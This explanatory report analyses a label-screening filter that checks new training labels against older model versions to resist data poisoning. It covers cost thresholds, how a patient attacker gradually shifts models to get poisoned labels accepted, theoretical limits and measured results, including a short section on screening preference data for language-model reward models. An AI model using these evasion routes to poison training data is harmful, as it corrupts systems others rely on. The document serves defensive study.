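In the batch with independent models, a label with two flags has a 20.5% chance of being bad. If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the company should therefore reject labels once they have two flags. Counting each false rejection as 1 and each false acceptance as 10, the errors under that rule total 318. The total is 530 if the company waits for three flags and 1,000 if it accepts every label. The maximum rule totals 1,862, which is worse than having no filter. It has the lowest total only when a false acceptance is more than about 110 times as bad as a false rejection.

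A ratio like that may be reasonable for an attack on something more serious than a cat flap. But the harm per label is hard to state for poisoning, because one mislabelled terrier may have no effect while the twentieth causes the flap to open for a dog. The harm from a false rejection also varies, since the company can spare another tabby example more easily than its first Sphynx.

The share of bad labels in the batch matters as much as the costs. The table gives the probability that a label is bad for three such shares, using the same four independent models.

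| Flags | 0.1% of labels bad | 1% bad | 10% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 20.5% | 74% |
| 3 | 42% | 88% | 99% |
| 4 | 95% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the company should wait for four flags in the cleanest batch, three in the middle one and two in the dirtiest. The models are the same in every column, but a flag is more likely to be a model's mistake when few labels are bad.

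The same reasoning can set a threshold on the patent's risk scale. Take one reference model whose probabilities are accurate, two categories, and annotators whose mistakes have nothing to do with what is in the picture. If a share *b* of labels is bad, and the model gives the category the annotator didn't choose a probability *q*, then

*p* = *qb* / (*qb* + (1 - *q*)(1 - *b*))

Suppose the model is 90% sure that a picture shows a dog and the annotator answers "cat". If only 1% of labels are bad, this one has an 8.3% chance of being bad. The annotator is still very probably right, because annotators here are right 99% of the time and the model is only 90% sure.

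If a false acceptance does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the best threshold on the margin scale (the gap between the two probabilities) is 0.98 when 0.1% of labels are bad, 0.82 when 1% are, and 0.31 when 5% are. At 10%, it falls just below zero, so the filter should reject every label that contradicts the model. The patent's example threshold of 0.50 suits a batch in which about 3% of labels are bad. The share of bad labels would be an obvious basis for the adaptive threshold mentioned in the patent, and the company could estimate that share from probes or by checking a random sample.

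An attacker breaks the assumption that bad labels are equally common for every kind of animal. The neighbour mislabels only terriers, so bad labels might be 1% of the batch but 20% of the terriers. A single threshold based on the average would be much too lenient for terriers. The company could use a separate threshold for each kind of animal if it had enough checked labels of each kind to estimate the share of bad ones.

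### Sending the doubtful labels to a person

A third option is to pay for a human check. If a review costs *C*r and always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile when *C*r is less than both the expected cost of accepting the label, *pC*fa, and the expected cost of rejecting it, (1 - *p*)*C*fr. The company then accepts a label if *p* is below *C*r/*C*fa, rejects it if *p* is above 1 - *C*r/*C*fr, and reviews everything in between.

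Suppose a review costs a quarter as much as a false rejection, and a false acceptance still costs ten times as much as a false rejection. Review then has the lowest expected cost for labels with a 2.5% to 75% probability of being bad. In the original batch of 10,000, only labels with exactly two flags fall in this range. There are about 169 of them, 35 bad and 134 valid.

Reviewing the labels that the two-flag rule would discard costs 42 and saves all 134 valid ones, cutting the total cost from 318 to 226. If reviewers are right only 95% of the time, the total is 250. Reviewing the 1,713 labels with one flag would cost more than it saves, because it would cost 428 and prevent 15 false acceptances, worth about 154.

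The band is less useful when the models are correlated. If all four versions give the same answer, every label gets either no flags or four, and in this example a label with four flags has only an 11% chance of being bad. The company would have to review 555 labels to find 60 bad ones.

### How long a window of old models holds out

A window of old models delays gradual poisoning, and a simplified case shows by how much. In this case, every animal has a position on a scale from 0 (obviously a cat) to 100 (obviously a dog), and the neighbour's terrier is at 80. A clean model switches from "cat" to "dog" at 50. The filter accepts the label "cat" only if the picture is at most 10 points above each model's boundary in the window.

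Each month the neighbour submits pictures up to the limit. This example assumes the worst case, in which the next version learns to classify everything up to the limit as a cat. (In practice, honest labels for the same dogs would pull the boundary back.) The limit stays at 60 while the window contains a clean version. Once the oldest version in the window has its boundary at 60, the limit rises to 70, and later to 80.

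| Versions in the window, saved monthly | Oldest version first contaminated | Terrier accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
| 4 | Month 5 | Month 9 |
| 12 | Month 13 | Month 25 |

With a window of *n* versions, the oldest one is contaminated from month *n* + 1 and the terrier passes the filter in month 2*n* + 1. Doubling the window roughly doubles the delay. Tightening the limit from 10 points to 5 keeps the terrier out of a four-version window until month 21, but the filter then rejects more honest labels near the boundary.

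Permanently keeping the first clean version stops this attack completely, because the limit never rises above 60. But the rule can discard many more valid labels when the data changes. Suppose the recent versions are nearly identical and together flag 5% of valid labels, and the first version also flagged 5% when it was new. A year later the company has customers in other countries and a different camera, and the first version flags 20% of valid labels. If its flags are unrelated to those of the recent versions, the maximum rule now discards 24% of valid labels, or 2,376 out of 9,900, compared with 495 without the old version. Letting the old version send labels to review but not reject them would reduce this loss.

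### The outdated model's veto

The maximum rule lets the most outdated model in the window block any new label, even if all the newer models agree with the annotator. For something really new, the blocking may continue after the January version leaves the window. Suppose the Sphynx is at 80 on the same scale as the terrier. Each rejected Sphynx stays out of the next version's training data, so when the January version drops out, the February version blocks the label "cat" instead.

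The neighbour gets his terrier accepted in month 9 because he supplies the intermediate examples himself. Honest annotators label whatever the cameras photograph, so the Sphynx is never accepted unless customers happen to own enough thin-coated cats to move the boundary gradually. In this simplified case, the filter eventually admits the patient attacker's labels and permanently excludes the honest annotator's, the opposite of what IBM wanted.

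A filter can also rely on the current model alone. In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González reject a sample if the current model gives its supplied label a probability below a cut-off, which they set at 0.1 in one experiment. For two categories, a cut-off of 0.1 equals a threshold of 0.80 on the margin scale. They note that setting the cut-off too high makes the model less able to adapt to natural change.

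Their second defence avoids the veto. They train a fast-learning model and a slow-learning one side by side and mix their predictions, shifting weight towards the slow one when the fast one starts doing badly on 200 verified samples. Each model's weight stays between 0.08 and 0.92, so the slow model can dominate the predictions during an attack without controlling them afterwards. This protects the predictions but does not change the training data, and it needs a trusted set that includes examples of whatever the attacker is targeting.

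### What no filter can guarantee

The examples so far depend on invented error rates. Some results hold for any method, given certain assumptions.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a learner that gets each example from an adversary with some fixed probability. The adversary knows everything about the learner and has unlimited computing power. The learner must reach an error rate below ε in each category, for any distribution of examples. They prove that this is impossible for all but trivial classification problems once the adversary's share of examples reaches ε/(1 + ε). A developer who wants 90% accuracy can therefore tolerate at most about 9% malicious examples.

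To see why, imagine an unfamiliar breed of cat and an unfamiliar breed of dog, each making up a fraction ε of the genuine pictures of its species. The attacker adds as many pictures of the dog breed labelled "cat", and as many of the cat breed labelled "dog". Both breeds now appear equally often under both labels, so a model can't learn from the data which is which, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of ε.

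The limit applies to any procedure that uses only the labelled examples, including a filter followed by training. It doesn't apply to a company that has other information, and a single verified picture of each breed would settle the question. Random mistakes are far less harmful than malicious ones. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird showing that some kinds of classifier can be learned at any rate of random label errors below one half.

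Tolerating a malicious share close to the limit takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if the share is Δ below the limit, the number of examples needed is at least on the order of ε/Δ², plus a term for the classifier's complexity. With ε at 0.1, reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000.

It can also matter whether the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare an attacker who corrupts a random subset with one who sees the whole dataset before choosing. They find that the second attacker is essentially no more harmful to learners that must cope with any distribution of examples. If the distribution is fixed, however, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that a fast algorithm can solve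 some problems against the first attacker but not against the second, even when the second corrupts a far smaller share of the data. An annotator who can skip pictures until a terrier comes up is closer to the second attacker.

These limits concern average error, but the neighbour cares about the prediction for one dog. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) study when a learner can guarantee that a single prediction is correct, even if an attacker has corrupted up to a given share of the training data to change it. Roughly, the learner can do this only when every classifier that fits the data almost perfectly gives the same prediction. They assume that some classifier in the family under consideration is perfect on clean data.

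The test adds several copies of the picture to the training data, first labelled "cat" and then "dog", and checks how well a classifier can still fit the rest. If it fits well both times, an attacker who could tamper with a modest number of training examples could have produced either answer. This is stricter than comparing four saved versions of the classifier, which are only a few of the many classifiers that fit the data.

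### Guarantees that depend on clean information

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate an upper bound on the damage any attack could do to a learner that first removes outliers (samples too far from the centre of their category) and then trains on the rest. The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to be close, and that the filter doesn't remove clean data that matters much. It applies to the overall accuracy of relatively simple classifiers.

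On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. If the filter knew the true centres, no attack could push the error above 7%. When it calculated the centres from the poisoned data, their attack raised the error to 40%. With 5% poison or less, even centres calculated from the poisoned data kept the error low. The gap at 30% poison is the best theoretical argument for keeping a reference model from before an attack, though this filter measures distance and IBM's measures disagreement. Knowing the true centres isn't always enough, because on film reviews 3% poison still raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text gives an attacker many irrelevant words to exploit.

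Clean information can also come from a few labels that the company checks itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a crowd of raters in which only a fraction α is reliable and the rest may collude in any way. Even if most raters are malicious, the manager can find nearly all the good items by rating a small number personally. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form one large group. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large, and the manager's own ratings show which one to trust. Without those ratings, a dishonest majority could behave exactly like the honest raters but favour different items, and the manager could not tell the two groups apart.

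The number of ratings needed from the manager and from each rater doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. But the number per rater can be very large, on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the fraction of raters who are reliable, β is the fraction of items that are good and ε is the tolerated loss of quality. With 40% reliable raters, half the items good and ε at 0.1, each rater must supply about 300,000 ratings and the manager a few hundred, ignoring constants. The researchers think the number per rater can be reduced. They also assume that reliable raters make independent errors, but a confusing photograph can lead many of them to make the same mistake.

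### Attackers who adapt over time

These guarantees all concern a single dataset, but the cat-flap company keeps retraining. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) bound the long-run damage from an attacker who watches every update and uses it to choose the next poisoned sample. They assume that each new sample is poisoned with a fixed probability and that the poison must come from a fixed, bounded set. They calculate bounds for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers, and leave deep learning to future work. A filter could keep the poison within a fixed set if its reference models never changed, but IBM's moving window can't, because each contaminated version changes what the filter accepts.

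Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a model that learns from a sequence of datasets, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous state. They prove that if an attacker poisons a constant fraction of the datasets and shifts their overall pattern, then in some cases no penalty guarantees that the model settles on the right answer. The poison looks the same as a real change in the world, so a penalty strong enough to block the poison also blocks the real change. A guarantee is possible if the number of poisoned datasets stays within a fixed limit, however long the sequence gets.

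Hu and Duan's defence against such rare attacks addresses a problem with any screen based on earlier models. A large disagreement between new data and the current model could mean that the new data is poisoned, or that it is clean and is correcting a model shifted by earlier poison. The defence compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them, so old poison doesn't distort the test. The neighbour isn't a rare attacker in this sense, because he adds a few pictures every month, and he is deliberately shifting the pattern with them.

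## Experiments on honest labelling mistakes

The calculations above used invented rates, with each model flagging 60% of bad labels and 5% of valid ones. Several researchers have measured such rates for honest mistakes, using filters that resemble IBM's. To know which labels are wrong, most start with a fairly reliable dataset and change some of its labels at random.

The experiments measure the filter's recall, the share of wrong labels that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

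### Filtering by several models

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, first published in 1999), Brodley and Friedl used several models to find wrong labels in existing datasets. A model can miss wrong labels in its own training data because it may have memorised them, so they used cross-validation. They split the data into four parts, trained the models on three, checked the labels in the fourth, and repeated this until they had checked every part. IBM's filter doesn't need cross-validation for a new label, because its stored models were trained before the label existed.

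The experiments used three kinds of classifier: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar sample) and a linear classifier. A classifier flags a label if it predicts a different one, however low its confidence. The majority filter removes labels with at least two flags, and the consensus filter removes only those with all three. The patent's maximum rule would remove every label with at least one flag, discarding more than either filter.

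For each of five datasets, Brodley and Friedl asked specialists which categories people tend to confuse, and swapped labels between those categories. The table gives the results for satellite measurements of vegetation at about 3,400 locations.

| Labels changed | Majority filter: bad caught / valid lost | Consensus filter: bad caught / valid lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 95% / 16% | 86% / 6% |
| 14% | 82% / 20% | 58% / 7% |
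| 29% | 63% / 29% | 34% / 10% |

With 14% of labels changed, precision was 40% for the majority filter and 57% for the consensus filter. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the original labels also contained some mistakes, and removing one of those counted as removing a valid label.

The classifiers' errors were strongly correlated. In the cleanest of the three cases, the nearest-neighbour classifier flagged 18% of valid labels. If three classifiers each had that rate and erred independently, all three would flag only 0.6% of valid labels, but the consensus filter discarded 6%. IBM's saved versions of a single classifier probably share even more errors.

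Filtering still helped the final model. With 14% of labels changed, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 76.5% without filtering, 82.8% after the consensus filter and 85.0% after the majority filter. With the original labels it scored 87.3%. The majority filter did better even though it discarded a fifth of the valid labels, because the consensus filter kept two-fifths of the wrong ones. Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data is plentiful and the consensus filter when it is scarce.

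Brodley and Friedl's dataset on Australian bush fires shows why overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a filter. It rates each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe fire). Before they had changed any labels, the majority filter removed about 95% of the days with a fire, leaving 49 out of 972. The decision tree's accuracy still rose, because roughly 70% of days had no fire and the tree now nearly always predicted no fire. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the measurements couldn't distinguish the severity levels, or that the ratings were too subjective.

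### A separate threshold for each category

If a model is more confident about dogs than about cats, a single confidence threshold treats the two unevenly. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) sets a separate threshold for each category from the data.

Cross-validation gives every photograph a probability for each category. The threshold for "cat" is the average probability of "cat" among photographs labelled "cat", and the threshold for "dog" is calculated the same way. The method flags a photograph labelled "cat" if its probability of "dog" reaches the dog threshold. If a photograph reaches several thresholds, the method uses whichever of those categories has the highest probability.

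In this invented example, the cat threshold is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.10)/4 = 0.55, and the dog threshold is 0.80.

| Photograph | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | Counted as cat |
| 2 | Cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | Counted as cat |
| 3 | Cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | Reaches neither threshold |
| 4 | Cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | Flagged: probably a dog |
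| 5 | Dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | Counted as dog |
| 6 | Dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | Counted as dog |
| 7 | Dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Counted as dog |
| 8 | Dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | Flagged: probably a cat |

For both photographs 3 and 8, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a class other than the given label. The method flags only photograph 8, because 0.6 is high for a cat in this dataset and low for a dog. IBM's formula scores both photographs at 0.2 on the margin scale and accepts both at a threshold of 0.50.

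The method also estimates the total number of errors. One of the three "cat" photographs that reached a threshold looks like a dog, so the method estimates that a third of the four photographs labelled "cat" are wrong. For "dog" the share is one in four, which gives about 2.3 errors among the eight photographs. Some variants remove that many labels, starting with those to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The developer then trains on the rest, giving extra weight to the categories that lost the most samples.

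Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the model's probabilities are accurate enough and the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category. Real annotators violate the second condition if, for example, they mislabel Sphynxes more often than tabbies in the category "cat".

The main experiment satisfied that condition by design. The researchers changed labels at random in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with different error rates for different pairs of categories. With 20% of labels wrong, recall was 86% and precision 67%, so the filter discarded about 11% of the valid labels. With 40% wrong, recall was 91% and precision 78%.

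| Training data | Accuracy with 20% of labels wrong | Accuracy with 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No labels removed | 78.4% | 60.2% |
| Every label that contradicts the prediction removed | 89.6% | 83.9% |
| Labels flagged by category thresholds removed | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Simple disagreement with the model accounts for almost nine-tenths of the improvement, which is encouraging for IBM's approach. When 70% of labels were wrong, the category thresholds raised accuracy only from 27.0% to 32.4%, presumably because there was too little correct data to train a useful filter.

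Precision is lower on mistakes that nobody planted. Northcutt and colleagues ran the method on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled images, and checked 500 flagged images by hand. They found a problem with 58% of them, but the share with plainly wrong labels was lower, because the 58% includes images that show several objects and pairs of categories that overlap, such as "tub" and "bathtub". Even so, removing the flagged images, about 10% of the training set, slightly improved accuracy.

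They also tried the method on Amazon reviews, with the star rating as the label. Most of the ratings it flagged looked wrong, but it also flagged sarcastic reviews. In one, a customer gave a single star and asked whether this was what today's music had become. The model, which treats a review as a collection of words and short phrases, did not detect the sarcasm and predicted five stars, so the method flagged a valid label.

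### Averaging over a training run

Cross-validation takes a lot of compute because it requires training several models. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) tested whether it is necessary, using images and tabular data with both artificial and real mistakes. Each method had to flag exactly as many labels as were wrong, so every missed error meant that one valid label was flagged by mistake, and precision and recall were equal.

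No method was best in every case. Cross-validation helped confident learning but didn't help consistently across methods. The most reliable method trained a single model on all the data and recorded its predictions during every epoch (one pass through the training data). It averaged each label's probability over all epochs, then compared the average for the given label with that of the most probable other label.

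This works because models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Suppose someone has labelled a dog "cat", and the model's probability of "cat" is 0.1 early in training, 0.3 in the middle and 0.9 at the end. Using only the last model would let the wrong label through, but averaging all three gives "cat" 0.43 and "dog" 0.57.

Of the methods tested, this one is the closest to IBM's stored versions, and it uses the average instead of the maximum. The comparison is loose because Pickler and colleagues' snapshots come from a model already training on the suspicious label, whereas IBM's versions predate it.

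### Combining the model with several annotators

IBM's filter consults other annotators only after the models have raised a suspicion. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, include them from the start. They treat the model and each annotator as separate sources of evidence and take a weighted average:

probability of a category = (*w*M*p*M + Σ*w*j*p*j) / (*w*M + Σ*w*j)

Here *p*M is the model's probability for the category and *w*M is the model's weight. For annotator *j*, *p*j is a fixed number *P* if the annotator chose that category. Otherwise, *p*j is an equal share of 1 - *P*. *P* is the average rate at which annotators match the majority on items with more than one label.

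An annotator's weight is 1 - (1 - *s*j)/(1 - *A*), where *s*j is how often the annotator agrees with others and *A* is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The model's weight uses the same formula with *s*j replaced by the model's accuracy against majority labels, and the result is multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

Suppose that *P* is 0.9, *A* is 0.5, and annotators agree with one another 90% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.8. The model is 85% accurate and items have 1.44 labels on average, so its weight is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84. The model gives a Sphynx a 0.1 probability of being a cat. If one annotator answers "cat", the combined probability of "cat" is 0.49, almost a tie. If a second agrees, it rises to 0.62 and the consensus label becomes "cat". IBM's formula scores the label at 0.8, so at a threshold of 0.50 the filter rejects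 it without requesting a label from another annotator.

Goh and colleagues tested the method on real mistakes, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that a large crowd had relabelled. They took the original CIFAR-10 labels as the truth. To make the task harder, they kept only 511 of the annotators, starting with the least accurate, so that many pictures had few labels. The majority label was wrong for 398 pictures. They ranked all 10,000 pictures by how suspicious the majority label looked. The counts below follow from the ratios they report for the better of their two models.

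| Basis for ranking | Wrong labels in the top 100 | Wrong labels in the top 500 | Recall in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | 25 | 83 | 21% |
| Model only | 87 | 255 | 64% |
| CROWDLAB | 83 | 275 | 69% |

The model was far more useful than agreement when labels were scarce, but agreement did better with about 50 labels per picture. Ranking by agreement then put 33 of the 76 remaining errors in the top 100, compared with 16 when ranking by the model. Most developers can't pay for 50 labels per picture, so their situation is closer to the one in the table.

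Goh and colleagues also tried giving all annotators the same weight, and performance fell surprisingly little. In the table's test, the equal-weight version found 279 errors in the top 500, four more than the full method. IBM's trust scores may therefore add little against honest mistakes, but this conclusion doesn't extend to annotators who lie on purpose.

The researchers worked at Cleanlab, which distributes the method as software. They measured how well the method finds errors but didn't train a model on the corrected labels, so the benefit to a trained model is unknown.

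### Comparing a label with verified examples

All the methods so far learn from the labels they are checking, so a bias throughout the dataset also affects the filter. *Verify your Labels! Trustworthy Predictions and Datasets via Confidence Scores* (Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko, 2024) avoids this with LabelTrust, which learns only from a small trusted set.

An expert first verifies a few samples of each category. LabelTrust trains a Siamese network to estimate how likely two samples are to belong to the same category. To check a picture labelled "cat", it pairs the picture with each verified cat picture and averages the estimates into a score between 0 and 1. The developer removes labels that score below a threshold.

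Krauß and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with ten verified examples of each. They gave test images random labels to imitate human error.

| Threshold | Wrong labels rejected | Valid labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 95.3% | 14% |

Recall is very high, but random labels are an easy test. A person who misreads a 7 usually takes it for a 1, whereas a random label is just as likely to be a 4. Brodley and Friedl's swaps between similar categories are more realistic.

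LabelTrust rejected a larger share of valid labels on colour photographs, which vary more within each category. With ten verified examples per category, it rejected between 30% and 85%, depending on the threshold. Verifying more examples helps. With 20 of each digit instead of ten, the loss of valid digits at the lowest threshold fell from 14% to 7%.

Training took about 35 seconds and checking a label takes less than a second, so most of the time needed is the expert's. In a trial on 60,000 digits, about 9% of them poisoned, LabelTrust first discarded 31% of the valid samples. The researchers then added five verified examples of each digit per round from the rejected samples. Once there were 35 of each, LabelTrust discarded only 8% of the valid samples. A model trained on the cleaned data scored 93.0% after the first round and 98.1% after the last, compared with 98.4% without cleaning.

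The 350 verified digits are 0.58% of the dataset (the paper gives 0.0058%, apparently a fraction that was not converted to a percentage). This figure slightly understates the expert's work, because the simulated expert picked only clean samples. A real expert would also have to check and reject poisoned samples.

### The same filters on a cleaner batch

Most of these tests involve many more wrong labels than a careful company would expect. The table applies some of the measured rates to the earlier batch of 10,000 labels, 100 of them bad. It uses Brodley and Friedl's results with the fewest changed labels, and Northcutt and colleagues' results with 20% of labels wrong.

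| Filter and data | Bad labels caught | Valid labels discarded | Share of rejected labels that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodley and Friedl, consensus, outdoor scenes | 90 | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| Brodley and Friedl, consensus, vegetation | 86 | 594 | 1 in 8 |
| Brodley and Friedl, majority, vegetation | 95 | 1,584 | 1 in 18 |
| Northcutt and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 86 | 1,048 | 1 in 13 |
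| Krauß and colleagues, threshold 0.01, digits | 95 | 1,370 | 1 in 15 |

These figures may overstate the loss of valid labels, since a filter trained on cleaner labels should discard fewer of them. But on the vegetation data, the consensus filter's losses fell only from 10% to 6% when the share of changed labels dropped from 29% to 3.5%. Much of the loss seems to come from samples that are hard to classify even with clean training labels.

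The data matters as much as the method. The same consensus filter rejects six times as many valid labels on vegetation as on outdoor scenes, where colour separates many of the categories. Back-door photographs of cats and dogs are probably more like the vegetation data.

A company would therefore do better to have a person review the flagged labels than to delete them. In the vegetation example, someone who reviewed the consensus filter's 680 rejections would find 86 of the 100 errors after looking at 7% of the batch.

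Choosing between methods is also harder for a company than for a researcher who has the correct labels. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, studied methods that learn from crowd labels while estimating how accurate each annotator is. When they tuned every method on clean labels for a set of news articles, the method that ranked first with default settings fell to fifth, and the one that ranked ninth rose to first. None of the 15 earlier studies they reviewed had systematically tuned its methods using only the crowd's labels, which may be all that a real project has. Published rankings are therefore a weak guide to which filter will work best on a new dataset.

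### Preferences between two answers

Developers of language models collect a different kind of label, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers to the same question. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores the quality of each answer.

Several reward models can screen comparisons much as several classifiers screen photographs. For each comparison, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and looks at the mean and spread across models. If four models give differences of -2.1, -1.9, -2.0 and -2.0, they all score the rejected answer clearly higher, so the annotator may have clicked the wrong button. If the differences are -4, 3, -1 and 2, the mean is zero and the spread is large. These scores give no good reason to reject the label, and the comparison may just be hard.

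The developer could also ask several language models which answer is better. Suppose a panel's unanimous answers were right about 91% of the time, as they were for Kohli's nine models, and its mistakes were independent of the annotators'. If 5% of the annotators' choices were wrong, an annotator's choice that the whole panel contradicted would still be right about two times in three. If 25% were wrong, such a choice would be right less than a quarter of the time. The panel would therefore be much more useful when annotators make many mistakes.

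The error rate is harder to measure here than with photographs, because one careful person may prefer the shorter answer and another the more thorough one. A filter that removes the less common preference may raise agreement between the labels and the models without correcting any mistakes.

### Mistakes that support one another

If an annotator mislabels one Labrador by pressing the wrong key, hundreds of correctly labelled Labradors contradict the label. A consistent bias is not corrected this way. Brodley and Friedl point out that if the same process labelled all the data, a model can learn the systematic errors of that process and still score well on held-out samples, because those samples contain the same errors.

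Cross-validation uses the labels in a batch to check one another, so it can keep a new breed that IBM's filter would exclude. Suppose a batch contains 20 Sphynxes, all correctly labelled "cat". If the batch is split into four parts, the models that check each Sphynx have trained on about 15 others and may have learned that hairless cats are cats, in which case the labels pass. IBM's stored models were not trained on any of the 20 and might reject them all.

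Cross-validation can also miss the neighbour's mistakes. If he submits 20 pictures of terriers labelled "cat", each is checked by models trained on about 15 of the others, and those models may have learned to accept the wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues measured a recall of 86%, but that figure doesn't apply to him because they spread their wrong labels at random over all the pictures in a category.

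Honest annotators also don't change their mistakes to get past the screen, but someone who mislabels on purpose can. If the screen rejects a terrier labelled "cat", he can try again with a more cat-like terrier. Nobody in these experiments responded to a rejection.

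## Experiments on deliberate poisoning

A filter that catches careless annotators may still miss an attacker who adapts to it. A test with deliberate poison has to check both whether the filter removed the poisoned samples and whether the model trained on the remaining data still fails. A filter can remove all the poison but also discard so much valid data that the model fails anyway.

### Models trained on separate slices of time

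The closest forerunner of IBM's dated reference models comes from network security. An anomaly detector learns from recorded traffic what normal traffic to a server looks like, and raises an alarm when new traffic differs. Labeling millions of packets (the small units in which data crosses a network) would take too long, so the detector treats the whole recording as normal. If the recording contains an attack, the detector learns to ignore that attack.

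In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues screened recorded network traffic before training a detector on it. They cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small "micro-model" on each. The 100 micro-models then voted on every packet in the next 100 hours of traffic. The screen discarded a packet if the share of votes calling it abnormal was above a threshold, *V*, and the detector trained on the rest. Giving more weight to micro-models that had trained on more packets worked slightly better than counting all votes equally.

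The method relies on attacks being short. An attack that lasts a day falls into eight or nine slices, which leaves at least 91 micro-models that have never seen it. Detection was best with *V* between 0.15 and 0.45. With equal votes and *V* at 0.45, the screen discards a packet once 46 micro-models object, so an attack has to be in at least 55 slices to get through. At 0.15, 16 objections are enough, and the attack has to be in 85 slices. (This assumes that every clean micro-model objects and no contaminated one does.)

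IBM's maximum rule corresponds to setting *V* to zero, since it rejects any packet that even one model flags. This would be unworkable with 100 models. If each wrongly flagged 1% of normal packets, independently of the others, the screen would discard 63% of normal traffic.

Cretu and colleagues tested the screen on real traffic from three servers, using two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl. They kept a further 100 hours of traffic for the test.

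| Detector and server | Attack packets detected: unscreened / screened training data | Normal packets flagged: unscreened / screened |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% / 100% | 0.07% / 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% / 100% | 0.01% / 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% / 100% | 0.04% / 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% / 77% | 0.84% / 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% / 61% | 6.02% / 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% / 87% | 64.14% / 2.40% |

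The traffic to www1 contained 99 attack packets among about 775,000. Anagram found all 99 and raised about 775 false alarms when its training data was screened, but found none and still raised about 540 when it wasn't. Payl did less well because it tends to miss attacks whose bytes look like the server's usual traffic, and better training data doesn't fix that.

These figures describe the final detector, so they show the screen's own mistakes only indirectly. False alarms rose in five of the six cases, as you would expect if the screen had also discarded some rare but harmless traffic. Cretu and colleagues intended the screen to discard such traffic, and they give the random parts of web cookies as an example of harmless data that a model of normal traffic is better off without.

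The results probably make screening look somewhat better than it is. The researchers report the values of *V* that gave the best detection, which they could identify only because they knew where the attacks were. The attacks in the traffic were also all one type, aimed at a particular kind of forum software. But roughly the same settings worked for all three servers, and the screened detectors recognised every copy of several well-known worms that the researchers added.

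### Separate slices and cumulative versions

Each micro-model trains on data from one period, while each version of IBM's reference model trains on all the ground truth so far. Suppose the neighbour submits a burst of mislabelled terriers in February and then stops. If the cat-flap company trained one model on each month's photographs, only the February model would be trained on his terriers, and the January, March and April models could outvote it. Under IBM's approach, the February, March and April versions would all be trained on the terriers, and only the January version would be clean.

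A majority vote makes sense for separate slices, but it would fail with cumulative versions, where only one model may be clean and the others would outvote it. This is a reason to use IBM's maximum rule, despite all the valid labels it discards, or the patent's alternative of training the reference models on different subsets.

Small slices are a drawback. If a company has 10,000 photographs and adds 500 a month, its February model would be trained on only 500 and would make many more mistakes than the full classifier. Cretu and colleagues faced the same problem and warn against slices so short that the micro-models are undertrained. They also found that false alarms increased when they used only some of their 100 micro-models, while IBM's example has four reference models in total.

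The system's equivalent of holding a sample for review is to send suspicious packets to a "shadow" copy of the server, which runs them under close observation to determine whether they are attacks. One version of the shadow server takes 44 times as long as the normal server, but such a slow second check is practical if the first check raises few false alarms. If the detector diverts 0.1% of normal packets, as Anagram did on www1, the average request takes only about 4% longer. If it diverts 6.64%, as Payl did, the average request takes nearly four times as long.

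### An attack that is always there

Cretu and colleagues then tested the case their method isn't built for by putting the same attack packet into every slice and into the traffic that the micro-models were screening. With *V* at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29%, 38% and 36% on the three servers. The false alarm rate stayed the same on two servers and fell slightly on the third, so operators would have had no hint that anything was wrong.

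This is the closest thing to a measurement of gradual poisoning, in which a patient attacker keeps submitting for longer than the window of old models covers. The match is inexact because the attack packet stayed the same throughout, while the neighbour's pictures change a little each month. But he submits pictures every month, so they would be in every slice.

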